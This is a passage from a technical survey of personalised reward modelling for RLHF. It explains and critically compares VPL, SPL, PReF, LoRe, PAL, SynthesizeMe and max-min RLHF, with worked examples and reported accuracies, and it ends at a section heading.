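The encoder can infer much more about z from the answers to some questions than to others. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user. If 90% of one kind and 10% of the other would choose response a, the answer provides 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify a user's kind. If the shares are 70% and 40%, it provides only 0.07 bits. If both kinds would choose at random, the answer provides no information, even though it is as hard to predict as possible.

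VPL looks for the set of questions whose answers provide the most information about z. For a candidate set of two to eight questions, it runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers (4 to 256 combinations) and calculates how much the answers would narrow the distribution of z on average. It repeats this for many sampled sets and keeps the best. The search runs once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions.

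The calculation treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. This keeps it simple, but it could overrate a question that almost everybody answers the same way, if the rare answer would greatly change the encoder's output.

In the control tasks, the chosen questions matched the performance of random ones with half as many queries. Poddar and colleagues also mention that about two chosen questions could match about eight random ones. They suggest using the method with language models but did not test it on them.

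### Tests on language data

The first language dataset, Pets, contains sentences GPT-4 wrote about birds, cats, dogs and rabbits. Both kinds of simulated user like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers cats to dogs and the other prefers dogs to cats, so they disagree on only one of the six possible pairings. A single reward model can score about 95% overall by getting the other five right and following the more common preference on the sixth.

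For a harder test, Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scores responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about one of these attributes and always chooses the response that scores higher on it. The UF-P-2 version has two types of user, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, while UF-P-4 has a type for each attribute.

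For UF-P-2, the researchers then kept only pairs on which the two types made opposite choices, about 4,000 for each type. For UF-P-4, they removed pairs on which all four types agreed, and then removed ties from each type's data, leaving about 7,500 pairs per type. The encoder inferred z from eight answers by the same user for UF-P-2 and from between two and eight for UF-P-4.

The table shows how often each GPT-2 reward model predicted the user's choice:

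| Reward model | Pets, cats against dogs | Pets, all pairs | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.27% | 94.92% | 49.84% | 53.48% |
| DPL | 70.62% | 95.00% | 49.57% | 52.92% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.75% | 61.49% |

The standard model could only score about 50% on UF-P-2, because whichever response it rates higher is right for one type of user and wrong for the other. The 25-point gap therefore measures how much knowing the user helps on pairs where nothing else matters. The gap would be smaller on a chatbot's ordinary prompts. With Llama 2 the gap was similar, 76.41% to 47.17%, although the researchers ran that test only once.

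The remaining errors may have little to do with identifying the user. When Poddar and colleagues trained on the honesty type alone, the standard model scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%. Both therefore mispredicted which response GPT-4 rated higher about 23% of the time, even with only one type of user. VPL's 74.75% on UF-P-2 is close to those scores.

Identifying the user was also easy there, because the two types disagree on every question and one answer is enough to distinguish them. The questions came from a fixed list of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, and an encoder that sees the same questions throughout training can learn what each answer implies. UF-P-4 has four types, so one answer cannot identify the user's type, which helps explain the smaller gain. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the fixed list as a limitation and hope that later versions will infer preferences from ordinary conversation.

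They also tested the effect of unreliable answers by reversing some of the answers given to the trained encoder. VPL still predicted choices better than the other models when 25% of the answers were wrong, and longer lists of answers made it more robust. If each correct answer identifies one of two types, the majority of two answers (with ties broken at random) is right 75% of the time at this error rate, and the majority of eight is right 93% of the time. When half the answers were reversed, which makes them useless, VPL did as well as the standard model.

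### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL on newer language models and got much worse results. On Pets, the version based on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, still separated the two types of user. On their version of UltraFeedback-P, it was hardly more accurate than a standard reward model:

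| Reward model | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.25% | 57.07% |
| DPL | 62.22% | 57.04% |
| VPL | 62.37% | 57.03% |
| SPL, their own method | 63.28% | 61.56% |

On UF-P-4, the encoder gave every user almost the same distribution over z. This failure is called posterior collapse, and it also occurs in other latent-variable models. The "posterior" is the encoder's distribution over z given the user's answers. Once the answers stop affecting that distribution, VPL becomes a standard reward model with an unused input.

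Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units. A unit is one entry of z, and it is active if the mean that the encoder gives it has a variance above 0.005 across the test data. On UF-P-4, none of VPL's 1,024 units was active at any of the three KL weights they tried, with either Llama-3.2-3B or a larger 8-billion-parameter model. They also replaced z with random noise from the prior, and the collapsed model's predictions hardly changed.

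They suggest two causes. First, preference data are noisy and long texts are hard to compress into a single vector, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model already receives the full prompt and response, and may fit the data well enough without information about the user. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam and colleagues, 2026) represents users by summaries instead of a single vector.

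The size of the KL term alone cannot explain the collapse. Kim and Kim used KL weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, so in the necklace example the KL term for the latent would add at most 0.00004 to the loss, while better predictions would reduce it by 0.62. But once the reward model's output no longer depends on z, z has no effect on the likelihood, and even a tiny KL term can move the encoder back to the prior. Kim and Kim observed such a drift during training.

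### Active units that do not help

On UF-P-2, whether VPL collapsed depended on the KL weight. These are the results with Llama-3.2-3B:

| KL weight | VPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL accuracy | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 62.04% | 0% | 62.59% | 73% |
| 0.000003 | 62.37% | 88% | 63.28% | 93% |
| 0.00003 | 62.29% | 14% | 62.69% | 70% |

At the middle setting, 88% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was only 0.12 points above the standard model's, so an active latent is not necessarily useful. The encoder receives the texts of the survey questions as well as the user's choices, so z could vary with the topics of the questions and contain almost nothing about the user. The active-units measure would not distinguish this from variation that reflects users' preferences. A collapsed latent is useless, but a developer has to measure accuracy to find out whether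 an active one helps.

### Why the two studies disagree

In one study, VPL's accuracy on UF-P-2 was 74.75% and the standard model's was 49.84%. In the other, they were 62.37% and 62.25%. The standard model almost certainly did better in the second study because the test data was different, not because the language model was better. If two types of user always make opposite choices, no single score can be right more than half the time on average. A single score can reach 62.25% only if the types agree on at least about a quarter of the test pairs. If the model is right on about 77% of the pairs they agree on, they must agree on about 45% of all pairs.

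The dataset sizes also suggest that Kim and Kim kept pairs on which the types agree. They describe no filtering, and their UF-P-4 has exactly twice as many training and test samples as their UF-P-2, so each type contributes 27,818 training samples and 3,021 test samples to each dataset. Poddar and colleagues' filter left different numbers per type in UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, so it would be unlikely to produce an exact doubling.

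Agreement between users reduces the possible gain from personalisation. If a model that knew the user could still predict about 77% of choices, as in the one-user test, there would be about 15 points to gain on the unfiltered UF-P-2, but VPL gained almost nothing. The pairs on which users agree may have hurt VPL more through their effect on training. On the filtered data, the reward model can do better than chance only by using z, whereas on the unfiltered data it can easily improve by learning what both types of user like. This fits Kim and Kim's suggestion that the prompt and response give the reward model enough information to do without z.

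The studies also used different language models, and Kim and Kim always used a positive KL weight, whereas Poddar and colleagues set it to zero on UltraFeedback-P. Neither study tried the other's combination of data and settings, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which users agree and pairs on which they disagree would help. Choi and colleagues (2025) claim that *CoPL*, another personalised method tested on UltraFeedback-P, captures both common and controversial preferences.

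### Guiding the encoder with a mirrored rater

Kim and Kim based their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), on how successful and collapsed versions of VPL differ. For each user, they created an imaginary mirrored rater who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. When VPL worked on Pets, reversing the answers changed the sign of the encoder's means but left the variances almost unchanged, whereas when it collapsed, neither the means nor the variances changed.

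SPL trains the encoder to produce the successful pattern. If μ and ℓ are the means and log-variances for the real user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the mirrored rater, the added loss is

guidance loss = ½ [1 + cos(μ, μ′)] + η · ½ [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)]

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If μ is (2, 1), the first part of the loss is 1 when μ′ is also (2, 1) and 0 when μ′ is (−2, −1). The second part is smallest when the log-variances point in the same direction. Kim and Kim give this part a low weight, η = 0.1. They multiply the guidance loss by a small constant and add it to the ordinary VPL loss.

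The mirrored rater only guides the encoder, and the reward model never trains on the reversed choices. On the filtered UF-P-2, the helpfulness type would be the exact mirror of the honesty type. On data where users sometimes agree, the mirrored rater also rejects responses that everyone likes, so it may not resemble any real person. The guidance loss depends only on the directions of the encoder's mean vectors, so an encoder can satisfy it with very small vectors that have little effect on the reward.

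SPL also changes how z is generated and how the reward model uses it. After drawing z from a normal distribution, SPL applies two transformations that can give the distribution a more complicated shape, such as several peaks. To guide them, the encoder outputs an extra vector, c for the user and c′ for the mirrored rater. SPL shifts z using half their difference, (c − c′)/2, which changes sign when the answers are reversed. It stretches or shrinks z using half their sum, (c + c′)/2, which stays the same. The reward model then uses the transformed z to rescale and shift each entry of a response's embedding, which gives z a more direct influence on the reward than adding it as another input.

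On UF-P-2, the improvement over the standard model was only about one point out of a possible 15. On UF-P-4, it was 4.5 points. Both improvements were larger than the variation between training runs, and SPL took only about 2% more computing time than VPL.

The guidance loss's contribution to this is less clear. Without it, accuracy on UF-P-4 fell from 61.56% to 58.53% with the smaller language model, although 79% of the units remained active. With the larger model, accuracy fell only from 62.21% to 62.08%. Replacing the special transformations with a standard version reduced accuracy by about two points with either model, so using the mirrored rater in the transformations seems to help more consistently than the guidance loss does.

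When Kim and Kim reversed 25% of the preference labels in UF-P-4, SPL still scored 61.41%, but only 58.08% if z was just another input to the reward model. SPL was more sensitive to the number of answers. With only two to four per user, it lost most of its advantage, scoring 58.12% compared with 56.94% for the standard model and 56.92% for VPL.

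## What other designs give each user a reward model?

VPL and SPL use an encoder to compute a user latent, which the reward model can learn to ignore. Other designs represent each user in other ways, such as with a few weights, an ideal point, a small network or a written description. The choice affects how easily a new user can join, because a handful of answers can determine two or three weights but not thousands.

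### Weights on shared reward functions

Suppose all users care about the same few qualities, but to different degrees. The reward for user u is then

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of base reward functions that all users share, and w_u is a list with one weight for each function. (In the earlier linear model, φ stood for the weights.) Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version of this design PReF. It learns the base functions from comparisons, so nobody has to decide in advance which qualities matter.

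When a new user arrives, the developer keeps the base functions fixed and fits only her weights. Suppose the two functions measure brevity and warmth, and every response scores 1 or −1 on each. The user answers three questions:

| Question | Her choice | What it suggests | Fitted weights (brevity, warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cool, or long and cool? | Short and cool | She likes brevity | (0.52, 0) |
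| Short and warm, or short and cool? | Short and warm | She likes warmth | (0.52, 0.52) |
| Short and cool, or long and warm? | Long and warm | Warmth matters more to her | (0.26, 0.82) |

If she always chose the response with the higher reward, each answer would rule out half of the remaining directions in which her weights could point, leaving an eighth of them after three answers. Since people are less consistent than that, PReF uses the Bradley–Terry model and a penalty on large weights:

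minimise over w: −Σ log σ(w · d) + (κ/2)‖w‖²

Here d is the chosen response's base scores minus the rejected response's. The sum runs over the user's answers, and κ sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the weights finite. The table uses κ = 1. After the third answer, warmth counts about three times as much as brevity.

This calculation is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. Learning the base functions is harder because the functions and the weights are both unknown and are multiplied together, so training can reach many different solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues begin with a table of users' choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They use a singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that best summarise this table, and start maximum-likelihood training from those patterns. Doubling every base function and halving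 every weight would leave all the rewards unchanged, so they also penalise large weights during this training to fix the scale.

The starting table is useful only if many users have judged the same pairs. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between about 1,500 people and 21 language models, has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added judgments from simulated users, about 50 per prompt. With 40 answers from each new user, using more than six base functions improved performance on these data only a little.

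PReF also chooses which questions to ask. It gives each possible question a score based on the difference d between its two responses:

score = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ σ′(w · d) d dᵀ + κI

The matrix H sums the information from the earlier answers about each direction in the space of weights, and I is the identity matrix. A high score means the reward gap between the two responses is still uncertain. PReF finds the direction with the most uncertainty and generates two responses that differ along it. In a simulation, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

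The rule does not always find the most informative question. After the first two answers in the example, it gives the third question the same score as a choice between a short, warm response and a long, cool one. But the fitted weights already predict that the user would choose the short, warm response 89% of the time, so her answer to that choice would probably reveal less.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using base functions learned from simulated users. Each volunteer answered 15 questions to fit the weights, then made 15 choices between a default response from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that the whole procedure can improve on the default. But the volunteers did not see responses improved with a single shared reward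 model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from personalisation.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward formula but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. To represent a user who dislikes warmth, the model therefore needs another base function that rewards coolness. LoRe computes its base functions from the embeddings of an existing reward model, and doesn't need several users to judge the same pair. It averages the training loss within each user first, so that a user who made thousands of comparisons doesn't dominate one who made ten.

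Bose and colleagues report that LoRe reaches 71.0% accuracy on PRISM for new users with about four comparisons each, against 61.0% for a single reward model. When Cai, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), LoRe scored 63.1% and the single model 64.2%, so the size of LoRe's advantage on these data is in doubt. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) calls the shared functions reward features.

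### Ideal points and learned embeddings

PAL, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes each user by an ideal point, like the model of shared distances mentioned earlier. As Bose and colleagues explain, it builds the ideal point from a small set of prototype users:

z_u = Q w_u
r_u(x, y) = −‖f(e(x, y)) − f(z_u)‖²

The columns of Q are the prototypes' ideal points, and the weights w_u are non-negative and add up to one. The embedding e represents the prompt and response, and f is a small network that maps embeddings and ideal points into a space. The closer a response is to the user's ideal point in that space, the higher its reward. For a new user, the developer needs to fit only the weights.

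Suppose the ideal answer to the necklace question is 50 words long for one prototype and 350 for another. If f leaves lengths unchanged, a user with equal weights on the two prototypes has an ideal length of 200 words. A single base function for brevity could not represent this user, because the reward would always rise or always fall with length. PReF or LoRe would have to learn a base function that peaks at a medium length.

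A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so a user's tastes can differ between topics. It replaces the distance to the ideal point with a dot product, and Bose and colleagues show that this makes the model a special case of learning each user's weights on shared reward functions.

In a test on Reddit summaries, the training data contained 100 comparisons from each of 20 raters. After 50 answers from each of 20 new raters, PAL predicted their choices with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for a single reward model. PAL lost this advantage when each training rater supplied 150 comparisons, scoring 63.8% against the single model's 64.3%.

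Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) developed P-RLHF, which uses a user embedding without training a separate reward model. Bose and colleagues describe it as an encoder that computes the embedding, together with a language model that takes the embedding as an input and learns from comparisons by DPO. The trained policy still implies a reward for each user:

r_u(x, y) = β log [π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)], plus a constant for each prompt and user

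The developer can store one vector for each user and run one language model for everybody. But a vector works only with the model it was trained with, and an encoder that works well on training users may not produce useful vectors for new ones.

### Learning a good starting point

PReF adjusts a user's weights until it finds the best fit, so the starting weights do not matter. Meta Reward Modeling (Cai et al.) adjusts them for only one or a few steps, so its starting weights act as a guess about a typical user and are trained to be easy to correct.

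The reward is again a weighted sum of shared base functions. In each round of training, the algorithm takes a few users and does the following:

1. It splits each user's comparisons into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%).
2. It starts from the shared weights w₀ and takes one step that reduces the loss on the support set: w_u = w₀ − α∇L(w₀).
3. It measures the loss of the adapted weights w_u on the query set.
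4. It changes w₀ and the base functions to reduce the query losses.

Suppose the starting weights are 0.3 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, and a new user chooses a long, warm response over a short, cool one. These weights give that choice a probability of σ(0.4), or 60%. With a step size α of 0.5, the weights move to −0.1 and 0.9, and the probability rises to 88%. Step 4 can improve the starting weights or the base functions to make such a change more useful.

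The algorithm also gives more weight to users whose preferences are hard to fit. It multiplies the query loss L_u of each user by

σ((L_u − τ) / γ)

where τ is a threshold, by default the median loss of the users in that round, and γ controls how sharply the weight rises. If two users have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7. With γ at 0.5, as in the experiments, the first user gets a weight of 0.40 and the second 0.60. A user can have a high loss because she has unusual preferences or because she answers carelessly, and the formula treats both cases alike.

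Cai and colleagues used only two base functions because more brought little benefit, so they had to store two numbers per user. After adapting to about three conversations from each new PRISM user, the method predicted these users' choices with 65.2% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a single reward model. Some of this gain came from newer embeddings, and the method's accuracy with the older ones was 64.9%.

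These small gains may come partly from better base functions and starting weights, which help everyone, rather than from adapting to each user. Testing the starting weights before adaptation would separate the two effects. Giving more weight to hard-to-fit users raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below chance, partly because each user had only a few test conversations, so some would score badly through bad luck.

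### Sparse mixtures of reward experts

A mixture of experts contains several small reward models, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given prompt:

r(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) · rₖ(x, y)

The router's weights gₖ(x) are non-negative and add up to one. In PReF, a user's weights are the same for every prompt, but the router's can differ between a coding question and a request for advice.

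Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that ordinary training gives every expert almost the same weight on every prompt, and the experts learn to behave alike. They added three terms to the loss. The first encourages the router to rely on few experts for each prompt. The second encourages it to use all the experts about equally over many prompts, since otherwise it could send everything to one expert. The third penalises correlation between the experts' reward gaps, so that they learn different things.

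They trained 20 experts on ordinary comparisons without rater identities. A language model then read the prompts on which each expert had the most weight and described what those prompts had in common. One expert handled competition mathematics, for example, and another requests for computer code. On the prompts where an expert had the most weight, it was on average 15 percentage points more accurate than the average expert. Without the added terms, the difference was almost zero.

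To adapt the model to a user, the developer keeps the experts fixed and retrains the router on her answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which the better response depends on a stated attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour. With 50 examples of an attribute, average accuracy rose 25.8 points, from 46.3% to 72.1%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points for the same design without the added terms. With five examples, accuracy rose about 14 points.

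These gains were measured on seven attributes rather than on people, and the model's accuracy started below chance, so it had plenty of room to improve. For five simulated users with mixed preferences, 50 answers raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 91.6% to 94.1%. The added terms also lowered accuracy on general preferences by about one point.

The storage needed depends on the size of the router. Wang and colleagues used a router with 128 hidden units. If the embedding has 3,000 entries, the router contains nearly 390,000 numbers, compared with a handful of weights in PReF. This is still much smaller than a separate language model, but the additional numbers make it easier to overfit a few answers.

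The experts' descriptions are also less informative than they may seem. The router receives only the prompt, so a description covers the kind of question an expert handles, not the kind of answer it scores highly. When Wang and colleagues adapted the model to reward innovativeness, the largest increase in weight went to an expert for questions with a factual error or an absurd premise. A user who read that description would learn little about her own preferences.

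### A written persona

Instead of numbers, a developer can store a description of the user in ordinary language. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, give this description to a language model, which acts as a judge and predicts which of two responses the user would prefer. Their method, SynthesizeMe, usually has between 5 and 15 of the user's choices to work with. It sets some aside for validation and writes the description in three steps:

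1. A language model guesses which response the user chose in each remaining pair and explains why. The program discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times with different subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the validation choices.
2. The model turns these explanations into a persona, such as a curious user who wants clear structure and balanced views.
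3. With the persona in the prompt, the program runs another ten trials to find the most informative of the user's past choices, and adds them as examples.

With so few choices, a bad explanation can pass the validation test by luck. If there are four validation choices, random guessing gets all of them right one time in 16. With ten independent guessers, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is about 48%.

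Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeping only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. These are the results with Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters:

| What the model receives or learns from | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with the persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
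| Judge with past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with both | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Single reward model trained on many users' comparisons | 71.5% | 63.5% |

For this judge, the gain came from the past choices, and the persona added nothing. Personas seemed to help a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% when it wrote personas using instructions that the larger model had helped to refine, though each figure had a margin of error of about four points.

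The single reward model was more accurate than any of the judges, although it had no information about individual users. It had been trained on thousands of comparisons from the same two datasets. SynthesizeMe is therefore most useful when a developer can't train a reward model on similar data, or can use a language model only through a paid service.

Writing a description takes up to 20 rounds of trials, and the description makes the prompt longer whenever the judge uses it. But it works with more than one model. Ryan and colleagues found that descriptions written by a small model could help a larger one, whereas a user's weights in PReF are meaningful only with the base functions used to fit them. The user can also read the description and correct it.

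The summaries of Nam and colleagues, mentioned earlier, are another kind of written description.

### From a reward to a response

A personalised reward model only scores responses, so the developer still needs a way to produce responses that score well.

The most direct way is to train a separate policy for each user. Wang and colleagues did this for two of their attributes, using 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning for each. For creativity, a language-model judge preferred the personalised policy's responses in 106 of 200 cases and those of a policy trained on general preferences in 91, a gap that chance could easily produce. Every new user also needs another training run, which takes a lot of compute, though training only a small add-on module for each user takes less.

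VPL and P-RLHF use a conditioned policy, which the developer trains once for many users. Producing a response takes about as much computation as with an ordinary model. The initial training is harder, because one policy has to suit the whole range of users.

With weights on shared functions, a developer can instead train one policy for each base function and combine them. Suppose πₖ is the best policy for base function k, with the same KL penalty for each. If a user's weights add up to one, as in LoRe, the formula for the best policy given earlier implies that the best policy for that user is

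π_u(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ · π₂(y | x)^w₂ · …

For example, suppose the brevity policy gives a short answer four times as often as a long one, and the warmth policy gives the long one nine times as often as the short one. A user with equal weights then gets short and long answers in the ratio √4 to √9, or 2 to 3. The formula is exact for whole responses but only approximate if a program combines the policies word by word. Bose and colleagues suggest serving LoRe's users with one policy per base function. This avoids training a policy for each new user, but combining the policies this way means running all of them for each response.

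Reward-guided decoding uses one shared language model and adjusts its word probabilities for each user. At each step, the program estimates the reward the finished response would earn after each possible next word, and makes words with higher estimates more likely. A reward model trained on complete responses may score partial ones unreliably, so the developer usually needs a second model to make these estimates. If the reward is a weighted sum of base functions, the second model can estimate each function separately and the program can then apply the user's weights. Estimating rewards adds computation for every word, but the language model needs no further training for new users. Shenfeld and colleagues used this approach in their PRISM experiments.

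The simplest option is best-of-N sampling. The shared policy generates N responses, and the user gets the one her reward model scores highest. This works even if the developer can't change or inspect the language model, and Shenfeld and colleagues used it with a ChatGPT model. Generating the candidates takes N times as much compute as a single response, and the choice is limited to what the shared policy already produces. With eight candidates, the chance that at least one suits the user is 57% if one in ten of the policy's responses suits her, but only 8% if one in a hundred does. A judge that compares responses two at a time, as in SynthesizeMe, also needs at least N − 1 comparisons to find the best one.

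### When weights or words are not enough

Weights cannot capture a user's preference for something that the shared base functions do not measure. Suppose a user wants formal language, but the base functions cover only brevity and warmth. If two responses differ only in formality, their base scores are the same, so every set of weights predicts a 50% chance of either choice. More answers from her would not help, and if the formal responses in her comparisons also happened to be long, the fitted weights would favour length instead.

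A developer can add base functions, but training may still miss a taste that few training users share, because capturing it does little to reduce the average loss. Each extra function also adds a weight to fit from the same few answers. In PReF's test with volunteers, the base functions came from simulated users whose tastes varied along seven attributes the researchers chose, so a volunteer with other concerns would have gained little.

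Some tests are set up so that this problem can't arise. In one simulation, LoRe predicted new users' choices with 93.3% accuracy after nine answers from each user. But every simulated user's preferences were a weighted mixture of the same ten reward models, so no user had tastes that such a mixture couldn't represent.

A written description can include a rare taste that no base function measures, if somebody can put it into words. Ryan and colleagues note that users may be unaware of their own preferences. SynthesizeMe infers the persona from choices, so users don't have to describe themselves, but a language model still has to find a description that distinguishes one user from another. Another language model compared the personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted, and found a strong match for 56% of participants. It also found one for about 47% of participants when they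 were paired with somebody else's persona, so many of the descriptions were quite general.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written for a chatbot. Responses that followed these instructions beat non-personalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses beat them 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Language models judged the responses in place of the users, so this is only indirect evidence about real people. But someone can plausibly recognise a tone or rhythm she likes without being able to ask for it, and her past choices may then be more useful than any description of them.

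## How does max-min RLHF choose one policy for groups that disagree?

A personalised reward model is useful only if the developer knows something about the user. But some answers go to users with no history, and others, such as a meeting summary, go to several people at once. In these cases, the developer needs one policy for everybody and a rule for choosing it. Max-min RLHF chooses the policy under which the worst-served group does as well as possible.

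Chakraborty and colleagues take this rule from egalitarian social choice theory. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* for the principle that society should maximise the lowest utility of any individual. They apply it to groups instead of individuals:

maximise over π: (the lowest value of E[r_u(x, y)] over all groups u) − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x))

Here r_u is group u's reward function, and E averages over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group is worst off. The formula does not include group sizes, so a group of ten people counts as much as a group of ten million.

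### The training loop

The grouping algorithm described earlier first produces a reward model for each group. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. Each group's reward model scores the answers, and the program averages the scores for each group.
3. The program picks the group with the lowest average.
4. It updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty. For this it uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

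Suppose each person values the necklace answer she prefers at 1 and the other at 0, and the policy starts by giving the long answer 90% of the time. The group that likes long answers then has an average reward of 0.9 and the other group 0.1, so the program trains the policy to give more short answers. Once long answers drop below 50%, the first group becomes the worse off, and the program trains the policy to give more long answers again. The policy ends up close to an even split, whether the groups are 60% and 40% of users or 99% and 1%.

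### Compromises and lotteries

An even split is a lottery in which each user gets the answer she wants half the time. Max-min training produces a lottery here because neither answer is acceptable to both groups. If there were also a medium-length answer that both groups valued at 0.7, always giving it would guarantee each group 0.7 instead of the lottery's 0.5. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy would then be this compromise. If both groups valued the medium-length answer at only 0.3, the lottery would be better.

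The objective averages over prompts before it compares the groups, so the policy can also favour different groups on different prompts. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and each group gets 0 from the answer it doesn't prefer. On the first prompt, a long answer is worth 3 to one group and a short answer is worth 1 to the other. On the second, the first group's preferred answer is worth 1 to it and the other group's is worth 3. Tossing a coin on both prompts gives each group an average of 1, but always giving the answer worth 3 raises each group's average to 1.5. A user who only asks the prompt on which the policy favours the other group still gets 0.

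*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimax theorem to show that the max-min policy is also the best policy for a weighted average of the groups' rewards. The weights are those that make the best achievable average as low as possible. Groups with positive weights all end up with the same reward, the lowest of any group, so a group that does better has a weight of zero.

### Experiments with simulated groups

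In the film-review experiment described earlier, a single reward led to reviews that were too long for the minority. With max-min training, the reviews were positive and short. This was an easy test, because such reviews suit both groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested max-min training on groups with opposed preferences. They trained the language model Tulu 2 for three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's on 50 test prompts, judging by each group's preference in turn. The table shows how often the trained policy won. In the 10:1 column, the first group in each pair is the majority.

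| Group's preference | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy enough for an elementary-school student | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Only a PhD student could understand | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Very informative | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

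With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. For the difference between two such rates, the standard error is about 10 points. The largest difference in the table, 60.0% against 45.1%, is therefore only 1.5 standard errors, and chance could explain it. No single comparison in the table is convincing by itself. (All the policies answered the same prompts, so an analysis prompt by prompt might be more precise.)

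Averaged over the three minority groups, max-min training is 12 points ahead of the single reward model trained on 10:1 data. The standard error is just under 6 if the three tests are independent, so the difference is probably real. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min reward models on equal numbers of raters from each group, which makes the 1:1 column the fairer comparison. There the average lead is only 4 points, well within the range of chance. Most of the advantage over the 10:1 model may therefore come from balanced data rather than the max-min objective.

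If the two groups in a pair always made opposite choices, their win rates would add up to 100%. The totals for single rewards trained on 10:1 data are very close to 100%, while the max-min totals are between 110% and 118%. This suggests that max-min training produced improvements that both groups liked, even for groups as different as the friendly and the unfriendly, although these totals are also subject to sampling error.

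### When the minority supplies little data

Max-min training protects a minority only if the minority's reward model is accurate. That model learns from the minority's own comparisons, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its model's error is therefore about ten times as large as it would be if the group had supplied all 10,000.

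*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) measured the effect of this error. In its version of the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority's reward was 70% positive tone and 30% brevity. It also used school mathematics problems, where both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. Formulas and small models generated all the preferences, and the researchers knew which group each comparison came from.

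Their own method, SharedRep, learns a shared set of features from everyone's comparisons and only a few weights from each group's. It resembles the personalised models that use weights on shared reward functions, but it trains one max-min policy. The table shows the minority's average score:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, max-min | Maths, SharedRep |
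|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Policies trained on learned rewards scored well below this, even with a 20% minority. Sharing features helped at every minority share for reviews. For mathematics, it helped when the minority was small but lowered scores at 15% and 20%, probably because the shared features suited the majority better and the minority had enough data at those shares to do without them.

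### The answer depends on the scale

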